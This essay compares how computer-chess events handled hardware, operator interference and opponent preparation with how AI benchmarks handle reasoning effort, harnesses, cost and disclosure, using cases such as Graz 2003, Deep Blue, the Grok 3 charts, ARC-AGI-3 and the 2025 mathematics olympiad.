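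Leela's standing now varies with the event. In *Lzero is number 5. engine*, Uski wrote that PlentyChess had beaten Leela badly in Chess.com's computer championship, and that Leela searches ten times as fast on TCEC's hardware.

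## What is the equivalent of equal hardware for an AI model?

A chess organiser can run two engines on the same computer. Outsiders can't do that with most leading AI models, which run only on servers that the developers or their cloud partners control. Testers pay to query the models over the internet and can try to equalise the inference budget and the harness instead, but people disagree about what counts as equal for either.

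### Ways to buy a better answer

Most current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an "effort level" controls roughly how much. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists five levels for that model, from non-reasoning to "xhigh". Longer reasoning usually raises the score, though by less and less. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds puzzle benchmarks, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at maximum on ARC-AGI-2. In that benchmark, the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, the model scored 97.5% at both levels.

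A tester can also let the model answer a question several times and give credit if any answer is correct, or have the answers put to a vote. Several copies of a model can work in parallel as agents, each on its own part of a problem, while another copy combines the results.

Tools also help a model perform better. ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the ARC benchmarks, consists of simple turn-based games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which the model could run its own code while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools because its human testers had no code interpreter.

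Outside programmers can also build the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, an agent that keeps one long conversation per game and can have a separate component build and test a working model of the rules. In July 2026, its makers reported a score of 100% on the public games, at a cost of $2,986. Five days earlier, Opus 5 had set the official record at 30.2%. The two scores are only loosely comparable because ARC Prize doesn't normally verify community entries and uses unpublished games for its official scores.

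### Three scores from the same answers

Pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right on a single attempt, and testers often average it over several attempts to reduce noise. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Consensus scoring, or cons@k, grades only the most common of k answers.

Suppose a model attempts each of four questions five times.

| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers | Most common answer |
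|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | none | right |
| 2 | 3 | 2, both different | right |
| 3 | 2 | 3, all different | right |
| 4 | 1 | 4, all the same | wrong |

Eleven of the 20 attempts are right, so pass@1 is 55%. The vote is right on three of the four questions, so cons@5 is 75%. At least one attempt is right on every question, so pass@5 is 100%.

If the model answers a question correctly with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

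1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02 and k = 64 this comes to 0.73, so a model that gets a question right once in fifty attempts will usually earn credit for it under pass@64. Voting doesn't reward rare successes like this. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so after another 60 attempts at question 4 it would probably still give the same wrong answer.

Pass@k suits work that can be checked, such as a program with a good set of tests. Without a checker, the user has k answers and no way to pick the right one. Voting produces a single answer without a checker, but it only works when answers can match exactly, as numbers do, and it takes about k times as much compute as one attempt.

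### The Grok 3 charts

In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3 and marketed it as the "world's smartest AI". The announcement included a chart of scores on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. The chart showed cons@64 scores for the Grok 3 models but only a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort.

OpenAI employees objected on X. The single-attempt scores ranked the models differently. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives 77.3 for Grok 3, 82 for the smaller Grok 3 mini and 86.6 for o3-mini at high effort. OpenAI's figure came from MathArena, a site that tests models on recent competitions. Tech Edition (2025) adds that Grok 3 also scored slightly below OpenAI's older o1 at medium effort.

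Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the allegations "Completely Wrong". LatestLY's *Grok 3 benchmarks misleading* quotes his explanation, "We just used the same method you guys used", which he posted with a chart for the previous year's competition. Tech Edition pointed out that OpenAI's earlier comparisons had mainly involved its own models. Mixing scoring methods in a chart of a company's own models can exaggerate its progress, but it doesn't put a competitor at a disadvantage.

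xAI had also published its single-attempt scores, so a careful reader could make the right comparison. The objection to the chart is still sound, because it set 64 attempts beside one. But the single-attempt scores don't establish that OpenAI's model was better either. The two AIME papers have 30 problems between them, so the gap between 82 and 86.6 amounts to one or two problems. An independent researcher later compiled a chart with cons@64 scores for nearly all the models, which dealt with the mismatch directly.

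### Why ARC Prize began to report cost

ARC Prize started publishing costs with its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark in 2025. A few months earlier, a preview of OpenAI's o3 had raised its ARC-AGI-1 score from 76% to 88% at an estimated hundred times the cost, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). *ARC-AGI-2* explains that brute-force search could eventually solve the puzzles given unlimited resources, so a score alone can't measure intelligence. ARC Prize chose cost as its first measure of efficiency because it allowed the most direct comparison with people. At the launch, The Decoder reported that a human panel solved every task at about $17 per task, while o3 at low effort solved 4% at about $200 per task.

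ARC Prize also ran a contest with a fixed budget, much like a uniform class in chess. An earlier version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 for 120 tasks, or 42 cents per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered and the best scored 24%, at 20 cents per task. Commercial systems had much larger budgets. In December, ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per task. The company Poetiq built a system on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly refined its answers. It reached 54% for $30 per task, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 at nearly 14 times the cost. None of the three results beats another on both score and cost, so the best system depends on the buyer's budget.

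The main leaderboard plots score against cost per task. When ARC Prize has tested a model at several effort levels, it connects the points with a line. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, these lines typically flatten as reasoning time increases.

Scores alone now hardly separate the leading models. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026, ten entries have the same 98.5% score on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The table doesn't include costs or harnesses, although ARC Prize's own tests show how much the harness can affect scores.

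### The same model in two harnesses

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies two causes in the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products, one that kept the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

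The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%, but the two tests differed in much more than the model. OpenAI ran its own test on public games at maximum effort. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on unpublished games, and only at high effort because it had little time. The choice of games matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones in the official harness.

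François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded by ruling out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

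ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses when it was released in September. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting conversations.

| Effort level | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
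|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The harness made a bigger difference than the effort level. Even the most expensive Provider Adapter run cost less and scored 34 points more than the cheapest Standard run. More effort also tended to reduce the total cost, probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it. An effort level influences how much the model reasons at each step, but the total cost also depends on how many steps it takes, so an effort level doesn't work as a budget.

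The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the case, because OpenAI's best score in the Standard harness still rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra. The 99.9% score, however, came from a different harness, so comparing it with 7.8% combines the improvement in the model with the change of harness.

A common harness can suit some models better than others, just as the ICGA's identical computers put Stoofvlees at a disadvantage in 2023. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning through a long task, but ARC Prize's official harness discarded that reasoning. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness, arguing that a future general AI should cope with minimal conditions. That is reasonable to test, but customers who use the developer's own settings will learn more from the Provider Adapter score. ARC Prize now reports both scores on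 its leaderboard, with labels.

### Tokens, money, time or operations

Chess organisers measured computing budgets in minutes on known machines. For AI models, a token limit seems the simplest equivalent, since providers count tokens for billing, but the amount of text it allows depends on the model and the type of text. Each developer has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same text can produce different counts. When OpenAI replaced ARC Prize's limit of 175,000 characters with one of 175,000 tokens, the change made little difference because OpenAI's tokeniser turned each character of the game grids into one token. For ordinary English, which has about four characters per token, the same change would have made the limit about four times as generous.

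Tokens also differ in how much computation they take. Producing one requires roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter, or adjustable number, that the model uses at that step. A model that uses a trillion parameters therefore does about ten times as much computation per token as one that uses 100 billion, so a shared token limit favours the larger model.

Comparing models by cost partly accounts for this, because larger models usually cost more per token. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that the model produced 42 million output tokens on the firm's tests, against a median of 62 million for comparable models. But its price was $50 per million output tokens, against a median of $10. Its output therefore cost about $2,100, while 62 million tokens at the median price would have cost $620.

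But sellers can change their prices at any time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the new model used 10–30% more output tokens than its predecessor but cost 31% less per task at maximum effort. OpenAI had kept the basic prices but halved the charge for rereading stored text, which probably explains part of the saving. A company that wants to look efficient can also sell below cost. ARC Prize calculates its figures from public retail prices rather than the provider's costs. Outsiders can check those prices, but they can't tell how much of a fall in cost per task comes from better engineering.

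Comparing a model's costs with human costs raises a similar problem. ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-3 testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. If it covered the 55 games in the unpublished set mentioned in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it cost about $342 per game, or 19 times what a successful tester received. ARC Prize also calculated what the energy used by a tester's brain would cost as electricity, which came to 0.067 cents per game. By that measure, the model cost about half a million times as much. This second comparison is misleading because the model's retail price also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit. Comparing electricity with electricity would be fairer, but outsiders don't know how much the model used.

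Elapsed time matters to someone waiting for an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in which Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. But time has a serious weakness as a budget, because a company can run 64 attempts in parallel in little more time than one. Faster chips, less busy servers and a faster harness also shorten the wait without any change to the model. Alongside Astra, OpenAI announced a harness change that speeds up computer use.

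The CCRL chess list could use time as its unit because volunteers ran a speed test on their own computers and adjusted the clock to match. MLPerf, a benchmark for AI hardware, can also time its entries because entrants declare their machines. But customers of a closed model generally don't know which chips handled their request or how many other requests shared those chips.

Counting arithmetic operations would avoid the effects of pricing and server speed, and testers can estimate the count for an open-weight model they run themselves. For closed models, they would need the parameter count and details of how the company runs the model, which leading developers generally keep private. Operations also aren't all equal, since a chip can do low-precision arithmetic faster and with less energy than high-precision arithmetic.

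For closed models, retail cost is probably the best main unit of comparison, because it includes repeated attempts and parallel agents, and outsiders can check it. Testers should publish the token counts and the date of the prices with it, so that readers can recalculate results when prices change. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, and 60% less for stored input. At the newer prices, GPT-6 Astra's runs in the table above would have cost at least 20% less for the same computation.

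### One score or a whole curve

Evaluators can plot score against cost to avoid choosing one correct budget. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine evaluations, and the firm also publishes the cost per task at different effort levels. According to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on this index in November 2026, on par with GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. A ranking by score alone would not show that difference in cost.

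Artificial Analysis plots scores against cost and marks the "Pareto frontier", the set of results that no other model can match at a lower cost. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, while OpenAI's models occupied most of the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore both claim to lead, and readers can see the basis for each claim on the chart. Such a chart would also have settled most of the argument over Grok 3, because it would have shown a 64-vote score at a much higher cost than a single attempt.

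The costs on a curve apply only to the tasks used to measure them. Under version 4.1.1 of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 and cost $1.67 per task. By late September, Artificial Analysis reported $3.26 per task for the same model at the same effort, apparently because the index had switched to different tests. Effort levels aren't comparable across developers either, since each developer decides what "high" means for its own models.

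Measuring a curve takes many more runs than measuring a single score, and each point has its own error margin. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as at low effort. With one run of each, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of each run on its unpublished tasks at $10,000, but all 12 of GPT-6 Astra's runs cost more than that, for a total of about $358,500 at retail prices. The policy allows ARC Prize to accept free computing credits from the companies whose models it tests if it discloses them and gives the donors no influence over the results.

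## What were the people operating the program allowed to do?

At the world championship, the programs had no direct connection to each other and played on an ordinary chessboard with a chess clock. Each program had an operator who played its moves on the board, pressed the clock and typed in the opponent's replies. The operator was usually one of the programmers, because the organisers doubled the entry fee for teams that sent somebody else. So the person at the keyboard usually had a strong interest in the result, and the rules had to limit what they could type during the game.

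### The rules in 2010

The ICGA's 2010 rules allowed an operator only to enter moves, answer the computer's requests for clock information, and synchronise the computer's clock with the one on the table. The operator needed the tournament director's approval before entering anything else. Operators also needed permission to ask the program whether it was still running, and teams needed permission to switch to another computer.

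These limits matter because even a small input can change a move. Some programs accept a "move now" command that cuts off the calculation, and an operator who plays chess well could use it when the program's current choice is a good move. An operator could also make a program calculate for longer than it should by entering a false clock time. In *draw against the rules in the WCCC*, a forum thread that Uri Blass started about the 2009 championship, Robert Hyatt recalled seeing people do this.

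Every monitor had to be placed where the opponent could see what the operator was doing. The ICGA's rules give no reason, but this was probably because a director supervising several games can't sit at every board, whereas the opposing operator is always there and has a motive to complain. H.G. Muller, another chess programmer, remarked in the thread that organisers didn't bother to enforce the rules until a participant protested. Visible screens would not stop a determined cheat. Hyatt pointed out that an operator could pass information to a program by varying the pauses between keystrokes or the path of the mouse, and he thought it physically impossible to prevent interference.

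The ICGA kept adjusting the rule on clocks. *Rules for the 12th World Computer-Chess Championship* (Winands, 2004) allowed operators only to enter moves and, while the director or a deputy watched, to answer the computer's requests for the time. The 2010 rules dropped this supervision, allowed operators to synchronise the clocks and added a warning that the director would punish misuse. By 2019, according to Chess Programming Wiki, operators could synchronise the clocks only under supervision.

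An operator who entered a wrong move had to tell the director immediately. Officials then stopped both clocks, took the game back to the point of the error, and used the available information to restore the clock times and settings. Both teams could then adjust their programs' parameters if the director approved. A human player who touches the wrong piece normally has to move it, but an operator's mistake isn't the program's decision. FIDE, the international chess federation, likewise exempts operators from the touched-piece rule in its *Playing Rules for Computers*, written for games between computers and people.

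The 2010 rules did not mention draw offers between operators. Such an offer had caused an argument in 2009, when the operator of a program called Joker proposed a draw. Blass objected that the game was between computers and that the operator had no right to do this. Another contributor found no restriction on draw agreements in that year's rules. Hyatt answered that a program's own offer was part of the move the operator relayed, while an offer between operators had always needed the director's approval. He said that an earlier director, Mike Valvo, would generally make the programs play on until the position was obviously drawn. If Hyatt remembered correctly, the restriction depended on custom and on who was directing.

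### Shredder against Jonny, Graz 2003

The lack of such a rule had already affected a world title. Before the last round of the 2003 championship in Graz, Shredder and Fritz were competing for first place. The organisers had already banned one entrant, List, because its author refused to let the code be inspected, according to a later account in the ICGA Journal. On 29 November, Shredder had White against Jonny, an amateur program near the bottom of the table, operated by its programmer, Johannes Zwanzger.

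ChessBase's *Fritz and Shredder win Computer Chess Championship* (2003) gives the moves. After Black's 33rd move, Shredder was displaying an advantage of more than ten pawns and was close to announcing mate. But it then gave the same two rook checks twice. The position after Black's 33rd move recurred after the 35th, and would occur again after the 37th if Jonny played the move it had chosen. A player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. ChessBase attributed the lapse to a bug in Shredder's interface, while Hyatt later described it as a bug in the program's parallel search.

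Jonny's screen showed a window with the word "info" and the German for "threefold repetition of position". Jonny also showed a score of 0.00, its evaluation of a draw. Zwanzger did not want a bug to deprive Shredder's author, Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, of half a point, so he played Jonny's move on the board and entered Shredder's reply. Shredder avoided a further repetition at move 38 and checkmated Jonny at move 51.

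The accounts differ on what happened between Zwanzger and the director, Jaap van den Herik. In the ICGA's statement, Zwanzger made the move, pressed the clock and then fetched the director, who ruled that it was too late to claim. According to Amir Ban, the programmer of Deep Junior, who was there, Zwanzger first went to ask van den Herik if he could play on, but van den Herik didn't hear or understand the question and told him to wait. By the time the director reached the board, Zwanzger had made the move, and the director thought he was claiming a draw. ChessBase's *Graz 2003* (2003), a Spanish report on the round, also states that Zwanzger had claimed the draw but carried on playing. Ban's version best explains this confusion and fits Zwanzger's later statement that he had not wanted the draw.

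After the game, the officials questioned both programmers, inspected Jonny's log and confirmed Shredder's win. They then called a meeting to explain the decision. Ban wrote that the officials learned only at that meeting, from Zwanzger, that he had asked for permission to ignore the message. Van den Herik replied that the operator might deserve censure, but his intentions did not change the technical sequence of events.

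Shredder's win over Jonny kept it in contention for the title. Game-AI Forum's *11th World Computer Chess Championship* lists Shredder and Fritz level on 9½ points out of 11. If Shredder had drawn with Jonny, it would have finished on 9 and Fritz would have been champion. Because Shredder and Fritz tied, they played two more games the next morning. The first was a draw and Shredder won the second, according to ChessBase's *Shredder wins the Computer World Championship* (2003).

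### Had anyone claimed a draw?

Levy, the ICGA's president, published the committee's reasoning. The championship rules had no procedure for claiming a repetition, so the rules of human tournament chess applied. These require a player to announce the intended move and claim the draw before playing it. According to Levy, the game could have been drawn if Jonny had displayed a draw claim, which Zwanzger would have had to report to the director, or if Zwanzger had gone to the director himself before making the move. Neither happened. The committee considered the message on the screen to be information rather than a claim.

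ChessBase objected that programs had always reported repetitions in a window like this one, and asked whether all earlier claims had been invalid too. It also found it odd that a completed move on the board should bind the program when officials corrected other operator errors. ChessBase sold Fritz, so it wasn't neutral, but the comparison with other errors is fair. The rules let a director take back a move that an operator had entered by mistake, but they had no remedy for an operator who deliberately passed up a draw.

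The wording of the message matters because a program may detect a repetition while playing for a win. JMZero made this point in a comment on *Human Interference In Computer Chess Championship* (migstradamus, 2003), a post on the technology site Slashdot, and suggested that programs should have to display the words "I claim a draw". In this game, a draw was clearly the better result for Jonny, because it was about to be mated.

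The committee decided that the message was only information, so Zwanzger had done what an operator may do by entering the move his program chose. That reading is defensible, but if the message was a draw claim, he had overruled his program. Levy's second route to a draw also let the operator decide whether to claim at all, and that decision was worth half a point in a contest between programs. Van den Herik defended this in the ICGA Journal, writing that if a program had no way of claiming, its operator might do so, as "a right and not a duty".

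Ban thought an operator should never be free to act against the program's interests. He imagined an endgame in which a program with a king, knight and pawn against a lone king loses the pawn through a bug, making the game a draw. He argued that no director would let the other operator resign instead of taking the pawn. Others were content with the outcome. In a 2004 forum exchange about the new rules, Vincent Diepeveen, whose program had also played in Graz, wrote that the play-off had produced a clear winner and that both teams had wanted to play it. This doesn't answer Ban's objection, because there would have been no play-off without Zwanzger's decision. Hyatt (2004) replied to Diepeveen that the Graz decision broke the operator rule, which he summarised as "Humans can enter moves and answer questions about the time... nothing more".

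FIDE already had stricter rules for computer play. The operator must obey every instruction from the computer and may claim a repetition only if the computer instructs them to. The operator may still accept or refuse a human opponent's draw offer, or resign for the computer, after consulting a person whom the arbiter has accepted in advance. These rules wouldn't have settled whether Jonny's window was an instruction, but they would have ruled out van den Herik's optional claim by the operator.

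The ICGA instead wrote its Graz ruling into the rules. The 2004 edition repeats that human rules apply, adds that they apply in particular to repetition claims, and cites the page of van den Herik's editorial. The 2007 and 2010 editions keep the sentence but cite a later issue of the journal, and the 2019 edition bases it on the latest version of FIDE's laws. FIDE's *Article 9* still requires players to indicate their move before claiming a repetition. migstradamus accepted that the committee had followed the letter of the law but thought this procedure made little sense for computers. It exists so that people check for a repetition on their own clock time, and a computer can detect one trivially.

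### Deep Blue's team in 1997

The most famous dispute about human help in computer chess arose six years before Graz, when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov had easily beaten an earlier version, Deep Thought, in 1989 (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*), and had won a six-game match against Deep Blue in 1996. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 rematch, Deep Blue won the second, the next three were drawn, and Deep Blue won the last to take the match 3½–2½.

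The rules let IBM's team modify the program between games. Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* reports that the team used these breaks to correct weaknesses that had shown up during the match. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, therefore describes the format as a machine and humans against a human. The permission wasn't unreasonable, since human players also prepare between games, but it means the score measured how well IBM's machine and its team performed together over the match. Six games are already a very small sample, and Kasparov didn't play all six against the same version of the program.

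Kasparov suspected that human chess players had intervened during the second game, which the rules forbade. IBM denied the accusation and said that people had intervened only between games. Kasparov asked for printouts of Deep Blue's log files. IBM refused, but later published the logs on the internet.

A chess program's log normally records the moves it considered, the scores it gave them and how far ahead it looked. If a person had replaced the program's move with a better one, an unedited log would show that the program had chosen a different move. Logs can therefore help outsiders check for this kind of interference, but their value depends on when outsiders get them. IBM held the only copy during the dispute, so a sceptic could say that someone had edited it. People also couldn't set up the position again to see what the machine would play, because IBM dismantled Deep Blue after the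 match. Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* notes that the machine never competed again. Kasparov never proved the accusation. If a neutral official had received each game's log as soon as the game finished, there would have been much less to dispute.

The ICGA's championship handled this better, despite its smaller budget. The opponent could watch the screen during the game, and in Graz officials read Jonny's log the same day. Some other events limited changes between games. Under Game-AI Forum's *Games Championship Rules*, if two programs meet several times with the same colours and might repeat a game, an operator has half an hour to modify the opening book, or may choose the program's first move.

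### Taking the operator out

After Graz, several people suggested removing operators. migstradamus proposed a neutral server to pass moves between the programs. migstradamus thought tradition was the main obstacle, since a physical board and clock let organisers use regular arbiters and human rules. Hyatt added that automatic games would allow three rounds a day. He already preferred the online CCT tournaments, in which programs connected to a chess server and played without anyone entering moves.

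Muller thought this made cheating easier. In the 2009 thread, he wrote that he had sometimes typed "draw" himself during a CCT event and that the server couldn't detect that the word didn't come from his program. He could also have rewritten the interface to pass a "move now" command to an engine. In a tournament hall, somebody might at least see him do it. Hyatt conceded that a server couldn't control what happened on an entrant's computer, but he noted that CCT programs had to broadcast their analysis as they played, so a move that didn't match the analysis would arouse suspicion.

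Muller had the better argument about computers in the entrants' own homes, where automatic play hides the operator but still leaves them able to interfere. TCEC deals with this by having programmers send in their engines in advance and running both engines on the organisers' own machine. A separate program passes the moves between the engines, keeps the time and checks for repeated positions. When a position occurs for the third time, this program can declare the draw itself, so no engine has to claim it and no operator can decline it.

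People still make many choices under this system, but they make them before the game and mostly for both sides at once. TCEC's organisers choose the hardware, time limit and openings. They also decide what happens if an engine crashes or a connection fails, and whether authors may send updates during a season. The authors choose which version to enter and its settings.

Someone also has to decide when a game is effectively over. Thorsten Czub recalled in the 2009 thread that at the 1993 championship in Munich, the director judged one unfinished game by the position's theoretical value and another, a day later, by whether the program could win it. Both decisions went against the same programmer. This is a single recollection from 16 years later, but it illustrates the inconsistency that automatic adjudication is supposed to prevent. TCEC ends a game early when the engines' own evaluations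 meet conditions set beforehand, so the organisers still choose the thresholds but can't change them to suit one position.

### Two gold-medal scores at the 2025 olympiad

AI models also have operators, who write the prompt, decide when to restart a failed run and choose which answer to submit. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of July 2025 showed how much outsiders rely on companies to disclose these choices. At the IMO, school pupils work on six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, and 35 of the 42 points were enough for a gold medal that year.

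OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35. Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company, wrote that the model had worked under the same time limits as the pupils, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. OpenAI also published the proofs.

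Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, for an advanced version of its Gemini model. It had arranged for the olympiad's own coordinators, who settle the pupils' marks, to grade the answers. It also disclosed some of the help the model had received: a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems, and instructions that included general hints on how to approach IMO questions. A year earlier, DeepMind had reported a silver-medal score. For that result, people translated the problems into a formal language by hand, and the system took up to three days on some of them.

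The organisers' complaints were partly about manners. Joseph Myers, one of the coordinators, said the IMO had asked AI companies to wait a week after the closing ceremony so that the pupils could enjoy the attention first. He said the jury and coordinators considered OpenAI's announcement rude. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the one organiser the company had spoken to asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so.

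Grading was the more serious issue, because both scores were exactly at the threshold for gold. Thang Luong of DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, pointed out that the IMO has an internal marking guide that outsiders don't have, and that losing one point would have turned a gold into a silver. But OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician could look for mistakes, and its result did not depend entirely on its own graders.

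Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed DeepMind's score, but the IMO said it could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether any person had been involved. The coordinators graded only the finished proofs, like a chess arbiter who receives the moves of a game but never sees the room where an entrant's operator is working.

The mathematician Terence Tao explained on social media why this matters. He imagined a team leader who gives the pupils several days per problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets the team work together, gives hints when they get stuck, and hands in only the best of their attempts. Pupils who would win no medal under the normal conditions might then win gold. Tao therefore warned against comparing models' results with each other or with the pupils' results unless the methods had been disclosed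 in advance.

### Chess between language models

Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, avoided most of these questions by running the models itself. On 5–7 August 2025 it opened its Game Arena with a knockout chess tournament between eight general-purpose language models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Each match lasted up to four games, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final.

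The harness did the operator's job by giving the model the position as text, prompting it for a move and entering the answer. The model had an hour per move and could not consult a chess engine or any other tool. The harness did not supply a list of legal moves. After an illegal move, the model had three more tries, and if these failed too it lost the game. Moonshot's Kimi K2 lost its match to o3 because of this rule, failing to find legal moves within the first few turns of all four games.

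The choice of three extra tries is debatable. Allowing none would have made the event mainly a test of whether a model can keep track of the board, while allowing unlimited tries would have made this ability hardly count. The choice is acceptable because every model got the same number, and Kaggle announced it in advance and published the code. A developer who quietly restarts its own model after a bad answer is also giving it extra tries, but readers can't tell how many.

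Kaggle treated the knockout as an exhibition and announced that it would base its permanent leaderboard on many more games, with every model playing all the others. In February 2026, Kaggle added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players bluff about their roles.

### Checking a proof and checking who found it

A computer can now check whether a mathematical proof is correct. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent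 checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Such a check doesn't depend on trust in Anthropic or on anyone's reputation. People have to confirm that the formal statement at the top expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and the software checks the rest. The result holds even if Alpöge wrote every line himself or Claude failed a thousand times first. Nobody has to judge whether the proof is complete, whereas the two gold scores depended on the IMO's coordinators and OpenAI's medallists making that judgement about arguments written in prose.

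For the same reason, the check doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying he had guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This disclosure is useful and fairly modest, since it credits a person with directing the early work. But it comes from an employee of the company that sells Claude, and it leaves open how many approaches Alpöge ruled out, how specific his suggestions were and when he stopped contributing.

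The answers matter to anyone who wants to know what Claude can do without an expert's help. A leading mathematician who steers a model away from dead ends may be giving it far more help than a chess operator who presses "move now", and no rule forbids that help, because a proof isn't a competition. To measure Alpöge's contribution, outsiders would need a dated record of the exchange with Claude, including the failed attempts, much like the record Kasparov asked IBM for.

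## How were programs tuned to known opponents, and models to known tests?

The operator rules covered only what people did during a game. A programmer could also gain an advantage months earlier by buying a rival's program, finding openings it played badly and storing them for when the two programs next met. AI developers have a similar opportunity because the questions in many benchmarks are public.

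### Killer books

An ordinary opening book contains moves that are good against any opponent. A killer book also contains lines prepared against particular programs, such as a variation in which the rival's own book leads it into a position it evaluates incorrectly. Programs of the 1990s were easy to prepare for because they were on sale and many always played the same move in a given position. A programmer could find a winning game at home and hope to repeat it in a public test.

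In *Fritz 4 and the SSDF*, Berger (1996) illustrated the effect with three 20-game matches from the Swedish rating list, between successive versions of the programs MChess and Hiarcs. The last column uses the Elo formula to convert each score to a rating difference.

| Match | Score | MChess's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| MChess 4 against Hiarcs 3 | 6.5–13.5 | −127 |
| MChess 5 against Hiarcs 3 | 16.5–3.5 | +269 |
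| MChess 5 against Hiarcs 4 | 6.5–13.5 | −127 |

Berger thought each new version "killed" the rival's latest one with prepared openings. MChess gained 396 points against Hiarcs 3 from one version to the next, and killer books probably account for much of that swing, although only a rematch with both books switched off could have shown how much. Better play in general could explain why the newer program won all three matches, but it is unlikely to explain so large a gain. At SSDF's rate of 70 points per doubling of clock speed, MChess 4 would have needed a computer about 50 times as fast to gain that much. Chance is an unlikely explanation too, because the two scores differ by 50 percentage points and the margin of error for that difference is at most about 26.

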